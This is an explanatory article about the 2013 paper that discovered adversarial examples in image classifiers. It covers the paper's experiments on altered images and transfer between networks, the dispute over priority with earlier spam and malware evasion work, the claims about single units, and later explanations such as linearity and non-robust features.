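# "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" and the discovery of adversarial examples

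## Image classifiers in 2013 and how the paper came about

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, is a paper about image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Its seven authors posted it online on 21 December 2013, revised it three times by the following February, and published it at the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. They reported that someone can make an accurate classifier give a photograph a wrong label of their choice by changing the picture too slightly for people to see, and that other classifiers often mislabel the altered picture too. They named such pictures adversarial examples. They also found that the classifiers' individual components, which researchers had been inspecting one by one for meaning, were no more meaningful than random mixtures of those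 components.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes in an image and outputs a label such as "7" or "school bus". As Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, the programmer supplies a model (a function with adjustable settings), and a learning algorithm fits the settings to many examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The programmer therefore doesn't write the rules for recognizing a 7 by hand. The input is a list of numbers, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list x of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

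A neural network is a model made of layers, each of which takes the output of the previous layer as its input. Each layer consists of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum h. One common function is 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Each unit therefore outputs a single number for each image. The last layer has one unit per label, and a final step converts their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the most probable label. The weights are adjustable, and a large network has millions of them.

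For an image x, the outputs of all the units in a layer form a list called the activation vector, φ(x). A layer with 100 units turns each image into a point in a 100-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.6 times unit 3 plus 0.8 times unit 17, and an image scores high on the direction when that combination is large. A single unit is the direction with all the weight on that unit. The paper's finding about meaning comes from comparing single units with random directions.

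Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a classifier, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises when each setting increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A training algorithm holds the images fixed and repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

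An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives one slope per pixel. For a small perturbation r (the change added to the image), the change in the loss is roughly each pixel's slope times the change in that pixel, summed over all pixels. To make the network classify a school bus as an ostrich, the attacker computes the loss as if "ostrich" were the correct label, then changes the pixels to reduce that loss.

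The slopes have an explicit formula in a small case. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper on fooling malware detectors that first came out in 2013, work it out for a network with one layer of units between the input and a single output g. They take the slope of g itself, which an attacker can follow just as well as the slope of a loss:

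∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ · δₖ(1 − δₖ) · vₖᵢ

Here δₖ is the output of middle unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from that unit to the output. Input i affects g only through the middle units, so the formula adds up one term for each of them. The factors g(1 − g) and δₖ(1 − δₖ) are slopes of the squeezing curve. When the output is close to 0 or 1, an attacker has almost no slope to follow, because g(1 − g) falls from 0.25 at g = 0.5 to about 0.001 at g = 0.999.

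### The networks and images

Szegedy and colleagues used networks of very different sizes. They trained the smallest on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Some of these were plain networks in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Another put a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input.

For photographs they used AlexNet, a network that Sutskever, one of the seven authors, had helped to build. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes training it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a labelled collection. AlexNet has 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Five of its layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position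 in the image. Its first guess was wrong on 37.5% of the test photographs, and on 17.0% the right label was not among its five best guesses. This was accurate for its time, and considerably better than any earlier result.

The largest network was the "QuocNet", named after Quoc Le. Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained this nine-layer autoencoder without labels on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, each 200 by 200 pixels (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). It had a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

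Szegedy and his co-authors measured how much an image had changed by its distortion, the square root of the average squared change per pixel. Multiplying the distortion by the square root of the number of pixels gives the Euclidean length of the perturbation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and √784 is 28, so a distortion of 0.062 corresponds to a length of 0.062 × 28, or about 1.74. On a scale of 256 grey levels, that distortion is a typical change of about 16 levels per pixel.

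That is larger than it sounds. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s, and the closest pair with different labels, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart. Lengths also grow with the size of the image. The same distortion of 0.062 has a length of 12.4 on a grey image of 200 by 200 pixels, so a length means little without the number of pixels.

### Two beliefs about accurate networks

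The paper tested two common beliefs. One was that the natural way to look for meaning in a network is to examine single units. To find out what a network had learned, researchers would pick a unit, find the images that produced its highest outputs, and name what those images had in common.

The QuocNet was a prominent example of this approach. Le and his colleagues were inspired by "grandmother neurons", the conjecture that some brain cells respond only to one very specific kind of thing, and looked for the equivalent in their network. They ran 37,000 test images through it, 13,026 of them faces, and measured how well each unit's output alone separated faces from everything else. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When they removed the images with faces from the training set and retrained the network, the best unit managed only 72.5%.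 The 48 test images that produced the highest output from the original best unit, and an artificial image that they optimised to raise that output further, also suggested that the unit responded to faces.

So a unit selective for faces did form without labels. Le and colleagues compared it with simple filters on the raw image, the best of which reached 74%, and with the best unit of a one-layer network, which reached 71%. Neither comparison rules out that a random direction in the same layer would have looked just as meaningful. Szegedy's group tried random directions, but on other networks.

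The other belief was that an accurate classifier gives the same label to all images very close to one that it classifies correctly. This seemed plausible because changing every pixel by an invisible amount does not turn a bus into a bird, and these networks did well on new photographs. But good test results support the belief less than they seem to. Goodfellow points out that researchers normally draw the training and test images independently from the same source. High accuracy then means that errors are rare among the images that source produces, but it does not show what the network does with an image that somebody has searched for. According to Goodfellow, most researchers had little reason to care about this before about 2013, because classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that one more was of no interest.

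### From a drawer to a joint paper

In an undated interview on the website of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, Szegedy dates the discovery of adversarial examples to 2011 and says they then went unpublished for "almost two years". Szegedy had agreed with a manager to write a paper called *Blind Spots in Neural Networks*, but recalls being "too lazy" to write it. Then Zaremba suggested combining the examples with other people's material in a joint paper on various intriguing properties. Several of those people dropped out because they thought their own contributions were not interesting enough, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples. This probably explains why the title is vague and why the paper contains two findings that have fairly little to do with each other.

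The date of 2011 is one person's recollection, years after the fact. Goodfellow, another of the seven authors, partly supports this account. His first written record of the work is a 2012 e-mail from the neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio, which confirms that the finding was circulating a year or more before publication, but not that it dates from 2011.

According to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of attacks on machine learning, Szegedy and his colleagues wanted to see which characteristics of an image a network had learned to rely on, and were not trying to attack it. They therefore searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected to see a different background or a visibly reshaped object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

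### Earlier attacks and the dispute over priority

Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the start of research on such attacks to 2014. They trace it to work on spam filtering in 2004.

Szegedy's group set itself nearly the same problem as early work on spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter adds up the evidence for and against spam, feature by feature. The spammer can insert innocent words or break up suspicious ones, but each change carries a penalty, so the spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that brings the filter's sum below its threshold. In the version Szegedy's group studied, pixels replace words and distance replaces the penalty. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. A year later, Lowd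 and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter (one that only adds up weighted features) to get past it.

Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had succeeded on only 0.025% of those files. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this target. The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, whose co-authors included Šrndić and Laskov, used a better method, which was to follow the gradient. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs and described each file by how often certain keywords occur in its structure. Deleting parts of a PDF can break it, so they allowed the attack only to add keywords.

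Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was nearly always enough to fool a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Small neural networks seemed much harder to fool, but only because their output was almost flat over large regions, which left the attack no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues got around this by adding a term to the attack that pulled the file towards typical harmless ones. They also tested an attacker who could not see inside the detector. This attacker trained a stand-in on 100 files, using the detector's answers as labels, and attacked the stand-in. The resulting files got past the real detector almost as often as those made with full access to it.

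Goodfellow accepts that this work came out earlier in 2013 and calls the two discoveries concurrent. He credits Szegedy's group with first observing transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another. Biggio and Roli say that their stand-in experiment demonstrated it first, at least for an attacker who trains the same kind of classifier on different data. The dates support that narrower claim. Szegedy's group showed broader transfer, between networks with different numbers of layers and between networks trained on different images.

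Biggio and Roli have less support for their claim that the 2013 evasion paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. Its digit demonstration, which turned a 3 into a "7", attacked a linear support vector machine. The changes also did not have to be invisible. They were limited to a total of 5,000 grey levels over the whole image, and in one version the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

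Szegedy and colleagues showed that a leading photograph classifier fails under changes that people cannot see, and that the failures carry over between quite different networks. The ideas of fooling a classifier on purpose and of using gradients to do it predated their paper. Goodfellow coined the name "adversarial examples" while helping to write it. The two groups of researchers were slow to learn of each other's work. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group in November 2014, and in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) he suggested that someone should try the same thing on a support vector machine, although Biggio's team had published an attack on one the year before.

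In 2024, ICLR gave its first Test of Time award, for papers from 2013 and 2014. The winner was *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, which introduced a widely used kind of generative model. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was the runner-up. ICLR (2024) praised it for drawing attention to how vulnerable networks are to almost imperceptible changes in their input, and for helping to start research on attacks and defences. The committee did not mention the paper's finding about single units.

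## The 2013 experiments: single units, altered images and transfer

The finding that the award committee passed over, about single units, comes first in the paper and has the weaker evidence behind it. Szegedy and colleagues took a set I of images that the network had not seen in training and looked for the ones that gave a unit its highest outputs. For unit i, the best image is

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ over all x in I

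Here eᵢ is the direction for unit i alone, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which in this case gives the output of unit i. They then put a random direction v in place of the unit:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩ over all x in I

"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" tests a convolutional network trained on MNIST and AlexNet. For each network, it shows the few images that most strongly activated each of four units and four random directions, with a caption for each row. One AlexNet unit was captioned as "sensitive to white flowers" and another as "sensitive to postures", while the random directions included one for white dogs and one for "spread shapes". The rows looked equally coherent, so the paper concludes that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a network represents.

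That is a strong conclusion to draw from 16 rows of pictures, which Szegedy's group judged by eye without reporting anyone else's ratings. In his reading-group notes, Shalizi objected that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. He cited an experiment in which people shown random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". He wrote that the missing baseline was how much meaning people would read into an equally large set of images picked at random. Without it, readers can't tell from the rows whether random directions are as meaningful as units or viewers find a theme in whatever they look at.

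### Later tests of the claim about units

A control experiment from 2026 suggests that he was right to worry. In a common test of whether a unit is meaningful, people see the images that excite it most and least, then choose which of two new images also excites it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the most exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently by using the least exciting images to work out what the unit was not about. This shortcut differs from the one Shalizi described, but it also makes units look more meaningful than they are. It doesn't fully explain people's success with the real top images, which was 83% and 80% on the same networks.

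Automated scoring does not remove the problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores did not distinguish trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from random ones.

The most direct test of the 2013 claim avoids asking people for themes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers, but those for textures and scenes apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colour names. For each unit they marked the places where its output was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the places where a concept appeared:

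overlap = (area where the unit is highly active and the concept is present) ÷ (area where at least one of these holds)

They summed both areas over the dataset and called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, although they report that changing it did not affect how networks ranked. A layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

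They then applied a random rotation Q to a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which replaced the units with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The score fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if units were no more meaningful than random directions. Smaller rotations produced smaller falls. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. If g stands for the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQφ(x)) = g(φ(x)). So the units matched human concepts far better than random directions that carried the same information.

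In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the score fell in both. They also found a likely reason for the 2013 result. Szegedy's group had looked only at a handful of top images, which show only the extreme end of what a direction responds to. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's overlap with the concept over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

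This test has weaknesses too, since it gives no score to a direction that responds to something recognisable but missing from its list of concepts. The advantage of units also depends on training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the outputs of each layer, considerably reduced the number of detectors. The 2013 paper doesn't name the AlexNet layer it used, so the two comparisons may involve different layers.

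Units can also be tested without a list of concepts, by comparing separately trained networks. If units were arbitrary directions, we would not expect them to be similar across networks. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that vision networks with different designs and training objectives do have similar units, and that these units also resemble responses in the brain.

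In language models the effect is much smaller. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another and measured how well their responses to new sentences correlated. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was positive in all 12 pairs of models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than either. Units had almost no advantage at the start of training and a growing one later, so the models mostly learned it. These results concern the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Units inside the layers may compare better with other directions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these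 units describe a model's computations as sparsely as specially learned directions do.

"No distinction" therefore does not hold in general. The weaker claim that single units are not the best place to look for meaning has held up better, at least in vision. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored directions by how similar their top five images were. In an early layer of a photograph classifier, the directions they found by clustering activation vectors scored higher than the single units.

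People agree with that ranking. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used the test with two new images to compare units with learned directions. They chose the contrasting images from similar categories to make guessing by elimination harder. In one network, people were right 85.1% of the time for learned directions and 76.2% for units. In another, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. However, the 2013 paper's claim was about random directions, which do worse than units wherever researchers have measured the difference properly.

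### Finding the smallest change

For the altered images, Szegedy's group had a precise problem and a measurable outcome. Given an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first condition demands the chosen label, and the second keeps every pixel between black and white so that the result is still a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, because the label jumps from one value to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. So they replaced the first condition with the loss for label l, which changes smoothly:

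minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The number c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is very large, the best solution barely changes the image, and the label stays correct. If c is very small, the loss dominates and the label changes, but the perturbation may be larger than necessary. They therefore solved the problem repeatedly for different values of c. The paper describes this as a search for the minimum c that works, which appears to be a mistake, since the smallest perturbation comes from the *largest* c that still produces label l.

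For each value of c, they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the gradient and uses its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. One version of it can keep every variable within fixed limits. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl). Neural networks offer no such guarantee, so perturbations smaller than the published ones may also work.

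The method worked on every image the researchers tried, in every network they studied. The best-known results are photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly before they were altered and "ostrich" afterwards. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, or less than 2 levels on a scale of 256. The researchers say they chose the printed examples at random. For the QuocNet, they trained a classifier on the last layer to separate cars from everything else, then altered images so that it missed cars it had recognised. They give no distortion for those images and did not test whether people could see the changes in any of the images, although changes of under 2 grey levels in the ostrich images seem almost certain to be invisible.

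To check whether any disturbance would fool the networks, Szegedy's group added random Gaussian noise to MNIST digits. With a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the noise made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, compared with about 10% for guessing. The adversarial digits had a distortion of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth as much, and the networks they were made for got none of them right, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

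Shalizi's notes give the noise level as 0.1, which makes the networks look much more fragile than they were. At that level, the paper reports an error of at most 18.3% for any of its MNIST models, and zero for two of them.

### Transfer between networks

The other surprise was that the same altered images fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on six small MNIST models. Three are linear classifiers, with no layers between the pixels and the labels. They are all called FC10, followed by a number in brackets that gives the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Szegedy and colleagues set it extremely high in FC10(1) to see whether adversarial examples would still exist. FC100-100-10 and FC200-200-10 have two middle layers of 100 or 200 units each, and AE400-10 is a classifier on top of an autoencoder.

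They altered the training images until the model under attack got all of them wrong, then tested the other five models on the altered images. The table shows the percentage each model got wrong, and the first row gives each model's error on the unaltered training images.

| Images given to the model | Distortion | FC10(10⁻⁴) | FC10(10⁻²) | FC10(1) | FC100-100-10 | FC200-200-10 | AE400-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
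| Unaltered | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Made for FC10(10⁻⁴) | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Made for FC10(10⁻²) | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Made for FC10(1) | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Made for FC100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Made for FC200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Made for AE400-10 | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
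| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The error rates in the table are hard to interpret without the first row, which gives each model's error on unaltered images. FC10(1) misclassified between 21.1% and 24.8% of the examples made for four of the other five models, but it also misclassified 21.2% of unaltered images, so these figures show little transfer. Transfer to FC10(10⁻⁴) was clearer, with its error rising from 6.7% on unaltered images to 38.2% on examples made for FC200-200-10.

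The clearest evidence comes from comparing adversarial examples with noise of the same size. At a distortion of 0.1, 35.9% of the examples made for FC10(10⁻²) fooled FC100-100-10, while random noise never did. But the examples from the two models that transferred best also had the largest distortions, so the table doesn't show whether they transferred better because of the models or because the images were changed more.

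The figures count any wrong answer, so they also don't show whether the second model made the same mistake as the first. Later researchers treat causing the same mistake in both models as a separate, harder problem. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, allows attacks 10 steps to cause any error and 300 to produce a particular label.

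All six models had learned from the same images, which might explain why they shared weaknesses. Szegedy's group therefore split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three new networks. Network A had two middle layers of 100 units each and learned from the first half. Network B learned from the same half but had middle layers of 123 and 456 units. Network C had the same design as A and learned from the second half. This time the group altered test images. The networks had misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of these images before they were altered. The group also tried the same perturbations enlarged to a distortion of 0.1.

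| Made for → given to | What the two share | Error at about 0.06 (%) | Error at 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | training images | 26.2 | 98 |
| B → A | training images | 6.25 | 96 |
| A → C | design | 5.9 | 43 |
| C → A | design | 8.2 | 27 |
| B → C | neither | 5.1 | 22 |
| C → B | neither | 8.2 | 50 |
| Gaussian noise | | 2.2 to 2.6 | 2.6 to 2.8 |

"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" says that a "relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples fool networks trained on different images. At the original perturbation size, the fraction is 5.1% to 8.2%, a real but small increase over the ordinary error of about 2%. The claim fits the enlarged perturbations much better, since 43% of network A's examples then fooled network C, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. The paper calls this enlargement 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two thirds. On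 an MNIST image, a distortion of 0.1 has a length of 2.8, about the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison, so these changes are no longer tiny.

Sharing training images seems to matter more than sharing a design, at least for the enlarged perturbations. But with only three networks and no repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of this is luck.

A bigger limitation is that the paper measured transfer only on small, non-convolutional MNIST networks, with distortions about ten times those of the ostrich images. It showed invisible changes on AlexNet and transfer on the digit classifiers, but never both together. The paper acknowledges having no results yet for convolutional networks on MNIST, and cites only early qualitative experiments with AlexNet as a reason to expect similar behaviour. Because the abstract presents the two findings together, a reader could easily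 conclude that the ostrich images also fooled other photograph classifiers. Perhaps they would have, but the paper reports no transfer rates for them.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) measured transfer between photograph classifiers directly, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, and averaging the results over 32 pairs of source and target networks. Examples transferred best when they came from networks given adversarial training, which is meant to make a network harder to fool. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, which permits a distortion of about 0.063. That is close to the distortion of the 2013 digits and about ten times that of the ostrich images.

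*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on human viewers, includes a test of whether people can see changes that transfer between networks. It used a competition-winning method that attacks several networks at once and picks, for each photograph, the smallest perturbation limit that is enough to fool a further set of networks. Even so, the altered photographs failed the test for being indistinguishable from real ones.

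## Theories of why small changes work, and tests of them

To explain why adversarial examples exist, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how strongly each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input, and they guessed where adversarial examples lie. The calculation shows that the guess can't be literally true.

### Steepness and the rational numbers

Most layers of AlexNet compute max(0, Wx + b), where W is the table of the layer's weights, b is the list of its constants, and max(0, ·) replaces negative results with zero. Changing the input by r changes Wx + b by exactly Wr, and replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Therefore

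‖layer(x + r) − layer(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖r‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any list of numbers. The layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, is at most ‖W‖. Because each layer feeds the next, the limits multiply. For AlexNet's eight layers of weights, the paper's values give

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000

This limit leaves out AlexNet's normalisation steps, for which the paper gives a formula but no number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and at that size the average distortion of the ostrich images has a length of about 2.5. The network's outputs could then move by up to 2 million. They would move that far only if every layer stretched the change as much as it could, so the figure is a poor guide to how far they really move. Szegedy's group acknowledged that a large limit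 does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one would rule them out. They suggested penalising large values of ‖W‖ during training.

"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" offered a guess at how a network can do well on test images when there are adversarial examples near all of them. It suggested that adversarial examples may be extremely improbable and yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". Every interval on the number line, however short, contains fractions, but a number picked at random is almost certainly not a fraction.

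A finite Lipschitz constant L excludes this. Suppose the correct label's score is higher than every other score by a margin M. A perturbation r moves the list of scores by at most L‖r‖, and so changes the gap between any two scores by at most √2 · L‖r‖. The label therefore can't change as long as

‖r‖ < M / (√2 · L)

With M = 10 and L = 793,000, this distance is about 0.000009. That is far less than one grey level in one pixel, but it isn't zero, and no adversarial examples lie within it. The same reasoning works around an adversarial example that the network gets wrong by a clear margin, so the network also gets every input in a small region around it wrong. "Steep" would be a more accurate description of networks than the abstract's "fairly discontinuous". The experiments do support the weaker claim that nearly every test image has an adversarial example within some small distance.

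### Many small changes that add up

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear rather than too irregular. They rejected the comparison with the rational numbers, although Goodfellow and Szegedy had co-written the earlier paper.

Consider a unit that only adds up weighted inputs. Its output for an altered image is w · (x + r) = w · x + w · r. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker gains most by changing every pixel by exactly ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

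r = ε · sign(w), which gives w · r = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. In an invented example with n = 150,528, ε = 0.007 and weights that all have size 0.01, the output shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.03. Every input changes by the same amount in both cases, but the aligned change has nearly 400 times the effect. This fits the 2013 finding that random noise did little harm. The effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to n only if the weights do not shrink as n rises.

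For a deep network, Goodfellow and his co-authors treated the loss J as if it were linear near x, with its gradient ∇J(x) in place of the weights. The same argument then gives

r = ε · sign(∇J(x))

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient only once per image, while the 2013 search computed it many times. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, to 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%.

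Changing every pixel by an ε of 0.25 moves an MNIST image a Euclidean distance of 7, more than twice the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's later comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice of ε by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can still read the digits easily.

They also moved a digit along the gradient-sign direction and found that the label stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. To explain transfer, they proposed that different networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a much less linear model, the figure was 54.3%.

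*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict version of the linear explanation. Networks built from max(0, ·) are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and their slope changes at the boundaries between regions. The strict version implies that an image and its altered copy lie in the same region. But they lay in different regions, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more boundaries than a random one did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong to me as a verdict on the whole idea, since the εmn argument only needs the loss to increase fairly steadily, which it can do even if its slope changes many times.

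### Predictive but fragile features

Linearity leaves open why a network's weights would line up with patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that these patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

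average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

average of [minimum over r of y · f(x + r)] > 0

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature helps a network classify inputs, but small changes to an input can stop the feature from being useful. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, fragile or not.

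To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They took each training image, say of a dog, picked another label, say "cat", and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then stored it with the label "cat", so to a person the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set from scratch and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. In one version they picked the new labels at random. In a harder version they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so a network relying on what people see would learn to misclassify normal photographs.

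| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images (%) | Accuracy on normal images from a reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained something that also helps to classify real cats. This offers a simple explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. In line with this, adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the altered images.

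*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels.

The main reply came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that fool one network but not ten others trained in the same way. The attack minimises

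loss(f, x + r, wrong label) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x + r, correct label)

where f is the target and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. These examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the harder version of the relabelling experiment. Training on the new examples gave 2.5% accuracy on normal images, against 23.7% for standard ones. So there are adversarial examples that contain nothing useful and exploit the quirks of a single network.

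Nakkiran also trained a vulnerable network on data with no fragile features. The network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and 10% of its training labels were wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They added that examples that don't transfer also teach a new network nothing, as they would expect from their explanation of transfer. I think both sides are right, and the remaining question is how common each kind of example is.

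Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to count the adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single network. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack on a network, they then measured how much the altered image changed the output of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A score near 0 means the other networks' outputs barely changed, and a score of 1 means they changed as they would if the image had really changed class. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful examples scored below 0.1. At 3/255 the share was 39.6%, and at 8/255 it was 0.2%. The smallest attacks thus mostly exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit what networks have in common.

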